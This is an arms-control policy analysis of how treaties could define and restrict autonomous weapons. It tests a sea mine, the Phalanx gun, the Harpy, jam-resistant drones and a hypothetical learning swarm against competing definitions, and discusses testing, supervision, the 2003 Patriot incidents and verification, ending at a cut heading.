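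The treaty does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch quotes one government's explanation that the soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision" to fire. Some mines can be set up either way. A mine that sprays steel balls in one direction is legal if a soldier watching the path sets it off, but illegal if it has a tripwire. The treaty thus protects human control without using the phrase, and a deminer can tell whether a mine is banned by looking at how it fires.

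The 1997 treaty defined anti-personnel mines more strictly than the CCW's 1996 protocol by dropping the word "primarily". The protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a government could argue that a mine was primarily for vehicles even if people could set it off too. States negotiated the 1997 treaty outside the CCW, without its consensus rule.

The Mine Ban Treaty left some gaps in its definition. It exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that set them off when someone tampers with them, and governments have disagreed ever since about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can trigger them by accident. Governments that go by the word "designed" in the treaty consider such a mine legal, while those that go by how the mine works consider it an anti-personnel mine, whatever its label.

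Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty defines the forbidden weapon clearly, which lets people recognise a violation, but a clear definition does not make a government willing to give up the weapon. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they had decided that they might need mines against Russia.

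### Counting and weighing cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over an area, and some fail to explode until a farmer or a child disturbs them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions defines it as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The convention then exempts a munition if it has all of these features:

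- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

This list exempts a cluster munition only if it has all five features, whereas China's test bans a weapon only if it has all five characteristics. A cluster munition that lacks even one of the features is therefore prohibited, and adding a sixth to the list could only widen the ban.

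The list makes the convention easy to apply, because a technician with the design documents can count the submunitions, weigh one and look for the two safety devices. Critics argued about the exemption itself. Some governments wanted to keep artillery shells that release two submunitions, each of which scans the ground as it falls, then selects and fires at a vehicle without human intervention after the crew fires the shell. The convention therefore exempts certain autonomous weapons, partly because they find their own targets. Its drafters were concerned about unexploded bombs and indiscriminate effects over a wide area, and sensors were one way to reduce both.

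That choice is already somewhat dated, because the figures were suited to bomblets that fall to the ground within minutes. A canister that releases nine five-kilogram drones, each with both safety devices and each hunting for one vehicle, would appear to qualify for the exemption even if the drones could search for an hour and travel far beyond the area their crew intended. A canister with ten of the same drones would arguably be a banned cluster munition, although adding the tenth barely affects whether anyone controls the others.

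Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have complied with it fairly well, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not parties. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States sent Ukraine some of its own in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

### Which definition could cover loss of control

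A ban on weapons "specifically designed" to be uncontrollable would cover almost nothing, because nobody designs a weapon in order to lose control of it. Armies may accept some loss of control, as when they buy drones that keep attacking despite jamming, but that is not the weapon's purpose. In September 2026 the chair of the expert group ruled out purpose as a test of which systems the group's text covers, in favour of what a system can do.

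The structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention might still be useful without its test of intent. Negotiators could forbid all autonomous weapons except those whose types, numbers and areas of operation fit a task that people can control. A government would then have to justify its weapon, and others would not have to prove that it was uncontrollable. This would probably be the strongest option and the hardest to agree on, because military powers would have to defend weapons they already use without anyone's approval.

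A technical list is easier to check but would need constant revision. If it specified a certain kind of radio receiver for recalling drones, armies might have a better way to recall them a few years later, or enemies might have a better way to jam the receiver. Such details would belong in an annex, like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A test based on what the weapon does would work better. Negotiators could prohibit any weapon that can go on selecting and attacking targets after its users have lost the ability to stop it. Engineers could test a prototype by cutting its radio link, and nobody would need to prove what its designer intended. But this wording would also cover many homing missiles, anti-vehicle mines and most seabed mines. The 1997 treaty avoided most of this problem by covering only land mines that a person sets off. A general rule about control cannot be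 narrowed as simply.

The 1907 convention suggests a rule that would allow a weapon to remain dangerous for only a short time after control ends. Such a rule would permit a homing missile that hits something or destroys itself within a minute, but not a drone that searches for targets all afternoon. The convention's one-hour limit for drifting mines would be far too long for aircraft. In an hour, a mine in a current of two knots drifts about 3.7 kilometres and could reach any point in an area of roughly 43 square kilometres, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of more than 31,000 square kilometres. To keep the drone within the mine's radius, the limit would have to be a little over two minutes.

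Negotiators would do better to limit how far a weapon can travel and how many attacks it can make after control ends, with separate limits for different kinds of weapon. They would also have to specify what ends control, such as when the command to abort no longer works. Otherwise, armies could claim that programming a target list the day before counted as sufficient control.

Even then, the rule would cover only weapons that people cannot stop. A drone that switches itself off two minutes after losing contact can still attack a bus in the first minute, and its operators may not have expected it to. The chemical, laser, mine and cluster munitions treaties do not define a weapon by whether people can predict what it will attack, so governments that want the ICRC's standard of predictability would have to write that definition without a close precedent.

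## Five weapons tested against the definitions

Negotiators can borrow wording from the treaties on mines, chemicals and lasers, but a definition that reads well may still forbid a gun that many navies rely on, or forbid nothing at all. Applying the definition to particular weapons would reveal such problems. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recommended that the delegates in Geneva do this. They wanted delegates to discuss why existing autonomous weapons seem acceptable as armies now use them, and in what places and over what periods they would stop being acceptable. They suggested loitering munitions and swarms of small drones as cases.

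Blanchard and Goussac point out that the autonomous weapons in service between 2010 and 2013 had not raised significant legal or ethical concerns, particularly among the public. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. So a definition that outlawed a warship's defensive gun would probably forbid too much. A definition would forbid too little if it allowed a government to build a weapon whose targets nobody can foresee.

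### A sea mine that nobody can disarm

The mine in this test floats below the surface on a cable and explodes when a hull touches it. It has no radio receiver and no timer. A device makes it harmless if the cable breaks, as the 1907 convention requires.

The navy that laid the mine cannot stop it remotely, but can send a minehunter to find and destroy it. Nobody supervises the mine unless the navy posts a patrol boat nearby, and the boat's crew could only warn ships away.

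The mine's behaviour is about as predictable as a weapon's can be, since it explodes only when a ship touches it. Its users do not know which ship that will be, which depends almost entirely on where the mine is and how long it stays there. The ship will probably be a warship if the mine is at the entrance to an enemy naval base, or a merchant ship if it is in a strait that merchant ships use.

Suppose that one merchant ship an hour passes through the strait, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of touching the mine. The chance that at least one ship touches it is about 2 per cent on the first day and about 88 per cent over 90 days, although the mine itself has not changed.

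### A ship's gun in automatic mode

The American Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its radar detects an object, and its software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship on its current path, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship at a speed within preset limits, which the crew can adjust.

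An operator watches the gun and can abort an attack at any time, but may have only a few seconds to do so. Bode and colleagues conclude from studies of air-defence systems that this kind of supervision often falls short of meaningful control. Operators need to understand how the system picks its targets, know what is happening around them and be able to question its recommendations, but they often cannot do all three.

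On some tanks, a similar system shoots down incoming rockets in a fraction of a second. The ICRC says the user of such a system can cancel an attack when necessary, while Boulanin and Verbruggen found that these systems react far too fast for a person to supervise the shot. Both descriptions can be true, because a crew can switch the system off before or between attacks but cannot react in time to stop a shot.

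On the open sea it is easy to foresee what the Phalanx will hit, because few things other than missiles fly straight at a warship at high speed. A friendly jet might, and guns of this type seldom have equipment to tell friend from foe. The risk of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft is greater in a harbour near an airport. Crews of air-defence systems generally reduce this risk by loading the flight paths of such aircraft into the system and keeping them up to date.

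Human supervision does not always prevent a mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, who could have stopped the ship from firing, were under stress and believed that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them.

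### An anti-radar drone

Israel developed the Harpy, a loitering munition, to destroy air-defence radars. It flies to an area its users have chosen, switches on a seeker that picks up radar signals, and dives into a radar that matches its instructions. If it finds none of its priority targets, it moves on to secondary ones.

The original Harpy operates entirely on its own after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen list a mode with a human in the loop only for related Israeli models, so presumably nobody can supervise the original or call it back. Its users know where it will search and what kind of signal it will home in on, but not which radar it will strike or when.

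Radars are relatively safe targets for such a weapon because, as the ICRC notes, they are unlikely to become civilian before it strikes. But a radar's surroundings can change. If the enemy moves a mobile radar next to a clinic, the Harpy cannot detect the clinic. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours, so the crew launching it needs to know what will be near the radars throughout that time.

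The Harop, another successor, can work with or without an operator. Its autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Against other valuable targets, an operator watches through its cameras and can abort until a few seconds before impact. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with a human in the loop. The Harop's classification therefore depends on which mode its users select.

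### A drone that finishes its attack after jamming

In Ukraine, soldiers reportedly use small attack drones that can complete an attack when jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot flies the drone by video, picks out a vehicle and locks on to it. If the link then fails, the onboard camera and software keep the drone pointed at the same vehicle until it hits.

The pilot can supervise and stop the drone until the link fails, but after that nobody can. This may matter less than it sounds, because the uncontrolled period can be short. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it is out of control for 18 seconds, less than the flight time of many artillery shells.

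How well the pilot can foresee the result depends on whether the software keeps tracking the right vehicle. It might switch to another one in smoke, or when two vehicles pass each other. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The technology has improved much since then, but tracking is still easier on an empty road in daylight than on a crowded street at dusk.

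A more autonomous version of the drone would search for another vehicle of the same kind if it lost the first. The pilot would then have chosen only a category of target, and the uncontrolled part of the flight could last as long as the battery. The two versions might look identical from outside and differ only in their software. The Russian drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may match neither, since it reportedly had no antenna to link it to a pilot.

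### A swarm that keeps learning

The last weapon is hypothetical. An officer sends forty drones across the front line to spend one hour searching ten square kilometres for artillery. The drones share their images, and after each strike their software adjusts what it treats as artillery. Once they cross the line, they receive no signals from the operator.

Suppose the swarm first destroys three howitzers hidden under camouflage nets. Its software then gives more weight to nets, and the swarm next attacks a haystack that a farmer has covered with one. It might then move on to market stalls with awnings. Nobody wrote a rule to attack stalls, and trials before launch might not have revealed this behavior, because they tested the software as it was at take-off.

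Where the swarm is used matters, as it does for the mine. Over an ocean with no civilian ships in range, its mistakes would harm no protected person. In an inhabited area, the officer could not work out how large a risk he was taking. How long the swarm operates matters even more than it does for the mine, because each strike can move the software further from the version engineers tested.

By 2017, armies and laboratories had tested swarms but had not formally deployed them in operations, and machine learning in weapons was still experimental. Drones with trained software have since become common, but most of that training takes place before launch. A weapon that keeps learning during an attack is harder to control.

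### What is known about weapons already in use

By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset. They found only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets on their own after launch. They also identified one guided missile in service, Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, that could search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack one without an operator's approval.

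Those figures are now old, but the gun and the Harpy still fit typical practice, which the ICRC described in December 2025 as attacking military objects mostly away from civilians.

Reports from current wars are harder to assess. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (September 2026) described growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already deploying them. Neither shows that a particular attack happened without a person choosing the target. A News noted in November 2026 that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

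The best-known disputed case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In March 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that forces in Libya had used it to "hunt down" retreating fighters without direct human control, and newspapers called this the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. The head of the company that makes the drone replied that it cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Bode and colleagues think it is difficult to verify which account is right. A drone that can work with or without direct human control leaves little evidence of which mode its users chose, unless investigators recover its records.

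There is good evidence that the mine, the gun and the Harpy exist and work roughly as described. The capability of the drone in Ukraine is plausible and widely reported, but whether a human was involved in any given strike is usually unconfirmed.

### The results

In the table, "not banned" means a government could own the weapon and use it within the ordinary rules of war. "Some uses banned" means a government could own the weapon but not use it in certain places or for too long. The last row differs from the others because the 2026 characterisation determines only which weapons the expert group's text covers.

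| Test | Sea mine | Ship's gun | Harpy | Drone in Ukraine | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's five characteristics | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Responsible command (outright ban only) | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Unclear |
| Legality (US-led draft articles) | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Unclear |
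| Predictability (ICRC) | Some uses banned | Some uses banned | Some uses banned | Unclear | Banned |
| Meaningful human control | Unclear | Some uses banned | Some uses banned | Unclear | Banned |
| 2026 characterisation | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |

China's test bans none of the five weapons. The sea mine, like a land mine, falls outside the ban only because it does not learn. The swarm does learn, and falls outside the ban only because it searches for artillery rather than killing regardless of target. The Harpy neither learns nor kills indiscriminately.

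The swarm and the mine fall short of China's test for related reasons. A weapon that attacks everything has little need to learn what a target looks like, and engineers usually add learning to help a weapon tell targets apart. Somebody could still build a machine that attacks everyone and learns only how to avoid being shot down. But in practice, weapons tend not to both attack indiscriminately and learn, so the banned class is even smaller than China's list of five requirements would suggest.

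The command test bans none of the four existing weapons outright, because in each case an officer ordered the launch and chose the area or the target. The test has this result because it grew out of a distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. SIPRI records that the chair of the expert group suggested this distinction in 2021, drawing on a French–German proposal. The Harpy would presumably count as partially autonomous, even though nobody can intervene once it is flying.

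The draft articles also leave all four alone, since an army could use each of them lawfully somewhere.

Only the ICRC's standard and meaningful human control usefully distinguish between the weapons. Both ban the swarm but would let a ship under missile attack at sea use the gun. A crew that left the gun in automatic mode in a harbour beneath a flight path would break both standards. Whether they allow the Harpy depends on how large an area it searches and for how many hours.

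### Why some answers are unclear

Under the European ban, the swarm starts within both human control and a chain of command, because an officer sends it to look for artillery. By the time it attacks market stalls, it has in effect replaced his targets. One could argue that it has left human control by then, or that it is still carrying out his order, but badly. The European paper's separate conditions settle the matter in practice, because the swarm's behaviour is not foreseeable.

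The legality test gives no clear result for the swarm. The draft articles require that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and whether the swarm meets this requirement depends on where the army means to use it. The swarm would probably fail if the army intends to use it near farms, but the articles may permit the army to build one if it claims that it will only ever use the swarm at sea.

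Most of the uncertainty about the drone in Ukraine comes from its two possible versions. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined, so its proposals do not cover the version that stays on the pilot's chosen vehicle. They do cover the version that can search for a replacement target, and would ban some of its uses. The version also affects whether the drone meets the test of meaningful human control, and nobody has agreed how many seconds without a working abort command are too many for that test.

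The drone is also hard to classify under the characterisation that states adopted in September 2026. That text would cover the design of a drone that could search for a replacement target, but it excludes targets that people have chosen. The drone's owner could therefore claim the exclusion for each mission where the pilot had picked a vehicle. If jamming then caused the drone to lose that vehicle and attack another, the exclusion should no longer apply, but nobody would know this until after the strike.

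Sources disagree about whether a mine is an autonomous weapon. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and UNODA's *What are LAWS?* lists land mines among weapons with autonomous functions. But the expert group's July 2024 draft excluded mines by name. Article 36 objected in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that mines do fit the draft's characterisation. The December 2025 draft did not contain the exclusion.

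Without an exclusion, the answer depends on the words "identifying" and "selecting". A contact mine responds to any hull that pushes against it, which is hardly identification in the usual sense. A seabed mine that compares a ship's sound with a stored pattern comes much closer. A government could therefore accept that the text covers its modern mines but deny that it covers its oldest and least discriminating ones, an odd result for a text meant to protect civilians.

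Even if the mine counts as autonomous, it is unclear whether anyone could keep it under meaningful control. Its users can choose a good place for it and keep other ships out, but it has no time limit, so their control lasts only as long as they keep patrolling. The ICRC's proposals are clearer on this. They would require a weapon that nobody can deactivate to have an effective way of destroying or neutralising itself, and a device that works only if the cable breaks would not be enough. They would not ban the mine everywhere as unpredictable.

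The final wording of the characterisation seems to cover some guns of this kind. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted paragraph, which requires that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Shooting down a missile kills nobody, but some of these guns can also fire at small attack boats, and the chair had explained that the test is capability.

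The text clearly applies to the swarm, but it is unclear where the weapon ends. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted version refers to components "operating together". The chair said that the meaning was essentially the same. EJIL: Talk! questions this, because in a military network the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Under the adopted wording, a surveillance aircraft that could pass images to the swarm might count as part of a weapon and need a legal review. The older wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

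This also makes a definition too broad, but by adding aircraft, sensors and computers rather than more weapons. The harm is limited because the text does not ban what it covers, but the breadth could give a cautious government a reason to oppose turning the same wording into a treaty.

### Does the fault lie in the weapon or in its use?

None of the tests clearly bans any of the four existing weapons. Any restrictions they impose are on where, when or how armies may use them. This supports the view that controllability depends mostly on how a weapon is used. The same mine is far more dangerous to civilians after three months in a busy strait than after a day at the entrance to a naval base. A crew can supervise and stop a Harop in one mode but presumably not in the other.

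Design still matters because it determines which uses can be safe. A mine with a timer can safely be left in places where a mine without one cannot, and a drone that can only hold the pilot's target needs less supervision than one that can look for a new target. A design can also make all careful use unreliable, as the swarm's does. A commander can compensate for a weapon's known weaknesses by choosing the right place and time to use it, but the swarm's weaknesses change after he has chosen.

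The army wants the swarm for finding artillery on land, and the ICRC would judge it by that expected use. If it were judged instead by the fact that the commander could send it over an empty ocean, even the swarm would be a problem of how the weapon is used.

Only the swarm has targeting software that can change during an attack without a person approving the change, and this fault is narrow enough to define. A ban on weapons with this fault would cover the swarm and none of the other four. Unlike China's test, it would treat learning during an attack as a sufficient reason for a ban. But it would not affect any weapon in the table that is known to exist. Protecting people from those weapons would require rules on where they can be used, for how long and against what targets.

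### Is the strictest class empty?

China's test, the European outright ban and the draft articles do not cover any existing weapon in the table. The strictest definitions therefore seem to cover no publicly known weapon at present, though they could cover future ones.

There is some evidence that militaries avoid such weapons even without a treaty. From the 1990s, Germany, Britain and the United States each worked on loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, but none of these projects got past development. Boulanin and Verbruggen list cost and technical problems among the reasons, but also controversy over letting machines select targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

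The South Korean company DODAAM designed a sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to carry out every step of an attack by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company said all its customers had chosen that mode.

This evidence is limited because it dates from 2017 or earlier, and the statement about the sentry gun comes from the company that sells it. The Harpy also supports the opposite conclusion, because Israel has exported it and similar weapons to many countries. Those buyers accepted a weapon that attacks without an operator, on the understanding that it would attack only radars in a chosen area. Armies seem to reject a complete loss of control but accept a partial one when they think the remaining risk is small.

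If that is right, a promise limited to the strictest class would require governments to give up weapons they already avoid. It would also do little to prevent future weapons, since China's test would permit even the swarm.

The ICRC's predictability test does better, because it would ban the swarm, allow the ships' guns, and restrict the mine and the Harpy. It works least well for the drone in Ukraine, the weapon most likely to be in large-scale use, because whether the test applies depends on a few lines of code that determine what the drone does when it loses sight of its target.

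## What keeping the promise would require, and whether others could check it

Years before anyone launches a drone, engineers write the code that determines whether people can control it. A government that promised to give up uncontrollable weapons would therefore have to start keeping that promise during research and development. In 2018 the expert group divided a weapon's life into phases, from the first study through development, acquisition and deployment to use and later assessment. Boulanin and colleagues warn against treating these phases as equally important. They would first work out what a person must be able to do during an attack, then use that to decide what designers, testers and trainers have to provide.

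### Stopping a project and reviewing it

Before a development project begins, a state needs to write a stop rule that sets the conditions under which work must halt. For example, a ministry could require engineers to stop work on a drone if, after two years, it still fails to respond to some abort commands or they cannot explain why it misidentifies tractors as tanks. Officials from outside the project would have to apply the rule, because a team that has spent two years on a drone will usually find a reason to continue.

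A moratorium is an older and blunter version of this idea. Blanchard and Goussac record that in 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots. A moratorium also halts work on weapons that people could control. A stop rule ends only the projects that fail, so it is easier for an army to accept, but it leaves the government to decide what counts as failure.

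Lawyers should begin their review while engineers can still change the design. Since controllability depends so much on circumstances, a useful approval would list the conditions it covers, as a medicine's licence does. If a weapon were approved to attack radars in a desert for up to an hour, a commander who wanted to use it in a town would need a new review. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a weapon can pass legal and safety reviews only if its functioning is understandable, predictable and explainable. If governments applied that standard strictly, the legal review would itself block weapons that failed to meet it.

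### How many trials are enough

Testing can show that failures are rare, but it takes many trials. If a drone has a probability *p* of attacking the wrong kind of object in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the drone passes all *n*, testers can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below the value that makes this probability 0.05. For small failure rates that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

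Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. At one live trial an hour, eight hours a day, 3,000 trials would take 375 working days. Simulation is much faster, but it tests only the battlefield conditions its programmers thought to include.

Even with this result, an army that launched 10,000 drones with a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 could expect nearly ten wrong attacks.

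The trials also have to be independent. If a drone flies 3,000 times over the same ten tanks in the same weather, testers learn almost nothing about how it reacts to tractors. The result is valid only for the conditions tested, so if the army wants the same assurance for each of ten settings, such as snow, smoke or a crowded road, it needs about 30,000 clean trials.

Limits on area, time and targets are strongly justified because they keep the weapon within the conditions that the trials covered. Engineers could build the weapon so that it will not arm until its user has entered all three limits. At their Stockholm workshop, Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that probably no single combination of controls suits every situation.

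Armies can also give a weapon a list of places it must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, but the list protects only the places that its data identify correctly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the likely cause, which found that the Pentagon's Maven targeting software had processed old data listing the site as a military compound. The site had been a school for more than a decade. A Tomahawk does not choose its own targets, so a promise about autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike, but an autonomous weapon using the same data could hit a school for the same reason.

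The promise should bar a weapon from changing its own targeting software in service, as the learning swarm does, but it need not bar learning altogether. An army could collect images during operations, retrain the software at a base, repeat the trials and the legal review, and only then install the new version. This could take weeks, and a new enemy decoy would keep working until the update arrived. Commanders will press for shorter tests, so the rule would be hardest to keep during a war.

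### Abort commands and jamming

An abort command usually depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses the link. They can let it attack unless it receives an order to stop, but then jamming prevents people from stopping it. Or they can make it stand down unless it receives fresh permission at short intervals. People then keep control, but the enemy can stop the attack simply by jamming the link.

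Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a headquarters, and a jammer covers everything within five kilometres of the building. The drone needs three minutes to reach the headquarters from the edge of the jammed area. If its permission expires after one minute, it stands down with more than three kilometres still to go. If the permission lasts three minutes, the drone reaches the headquarters, but nobody can call it off over the last five kilometres.

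Better links can ease this conflict. For instance, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, though the cable limits its range. Boulanin and colleagues advise armies to expect jamming and to rely more on other controls, such as a narrow range of target types and a fail-safe. They add that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels to its target area than once it is armed and searching. An army could therefore let a drone keep flying without a link but not let it begin a new search.

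A self-deactivation device needs no link to the operators, so a timer disables the weapon at a known time even if they are dead or the enemy is jamming every frequency. A device that disables the weapon at a geographic boundary is less dependable because it relies on navigation signals, which the enemy can jam or fake.

But a timer does nothing about what happens before it runs out, and timers can fail. If one in 100 fails, 1,000 launches will leave ten live weapons on average. Adding a second device with the same failure rate would reduce that average to 0.1, but only if the two fail independently, which they won't if they share a battery.

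Negotiators would also have to define deactivation. A drone that self-destructs over a village may hurt people there, while one that only disarms itself leaves explosives on the ground and a machine for the enemy to study.

### How many people a swarm needs

Even with a perfect link, people need time to review proposed attacks. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, each of which proposes an attack every ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each proposal. Together, the munitions make ten proposals a minute, which take five minutes of work to review, so five people would be fully occupied, with no time to rest or consult anyone. Reviewing proposals around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take fifteen people.

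The proposals may not be evenly spread. If all 100 munitions reach a column of vehicles together and propose attacks within one minute, reviewing the proposals takes fifty minutes of work. Five people would need ten minutes to do it, and finishing within one minute would take fifty people. One reviewer can therefore supervise twenty munitions if the proposals are evenly spaced, but only two if they all arrive in the same minute.

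If an army has only enough human reviewers for the average number of proposed attacks, some proposals won't be reviewed in time when the swarm is busiest. A serious promise would require the munitions to hold fire in those cases, even though some targets would escape, because attacking anyway would remove the human check. It would also limit how many munitions an army may launch for each reviewer.

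Some researchers think supervision needs far more people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which assigns one person to each vehicle and one to each payload, plus a safety officer. A swarm of 100 munitions with one payload each would need 201 people. An army is unlikely to launch a swarm that needs so many, since about half as many people could fly the munitions by remote control.

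Reviewers may miss mistakes even when there are enough of them. According to research that Boulanin and colleagues summarise, operators watch a machine less closely the more reliable they believe it is, especially when they have several tasks or machines to manage. This is one form of automation bias.

As the software makes fewer mistakes, its supervisors have less reason to stay alert for the ones that remain. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each proposal sees 120 an hour. If the software makes one mistake in 100 proposals, the reviewer encounters a mistake about every 50 minutes. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, the reviewer encounters one about every eight hours, and may work a whole shift in which approving everything would have been right.

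An army could measure how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes by mixing false proposals into the real ones, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray screens to test their staff. If one in 100 of the software's proposals is wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those mistakes, they approve one wrong attack in every 500 proposals. If they catch only 20 per cent, they approve one in every 125. A government that reported such figures would reveal more about its control over a weapon than one that only declared that a human was in the loop.

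### The Patriot crews in 2003

Trained crews were in charge of the Patriot batteries that shot down the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 in 2003. In CNAS (2017), the US Army psychologist John Hawley explained that Patriot can run in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. He considered it one of the first American systems to bring "lethal autonomy" into combat.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first incident. On the night of 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading directly for the battery. The system sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In the second incident, the system classified the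 F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were based on models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

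An American general then asked Hawley and his colleagues how the Army had got into this position. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the fault and the Army did not teach its crews about it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

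Another reason, according to an Army briefing from July 2003, is that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights, so the batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Fatal mistakes can be so rare that testers would need more than 61,000 trials without one to show a rate lower than this. The board noted that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could happen somewhere.

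The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

Two incidents are too few to establish how often supervisors defer to a machine, and other faults contributed to both. A more sceptical crew with no view of the wider airspace might also have fired at the Tornado. Telling operators to trust machines less is not enough either. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the 1988 *Vincennes* shooting to too little trust, because the crew acted against correct information from their computer.

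The better remedy is to teach operators when to trust the machine. Hawley recommends that they learn how the weapon works and where it fails, and practise unusual cases. Training has to continue for as long as they operate the weapon, because people lose skills they do not use. There is also evidence that people are more alert when they search for something themselves than when they monitor a system. Designers could therefore have operators mark the target on the video before seeing what the software has chosen.

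The shootings also show that, to meet a duty to investigate, armies have to decide before a war what their weapons will record. The British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and they praised the US Army's cooperation. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. Armies should also decide in advance who can suspend use of other weapons of the same type during an investigation.

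### What inspectors could find

A government could fulfil all these duties and still be unable to prove it to a rival, because much of the evidence is in software and training. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the problem as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with their treaty obligations. It quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively".

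Inspections before use are unlikely to meet that standard. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers them almost useless for this purpose, because the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending on its software. Armies would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

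Inspectors could verify a ban on all armed drones, since bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But Altmann estimates that around 40 countries already have armed drones, and he does not expect them to give these up soon.

Inspectors could still check that a drone has a receiver for abort commands, then cut its link and see whether it stands down. That would prove that the army has compliant software, but not that it will use it in a war. ICRAC suggests tamper-proof monitors and tags for declared weapons. These might reveal that someone had opened a drone after the inspection, but an army may be able to update the software without opening it.

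### Sealed records of each attack

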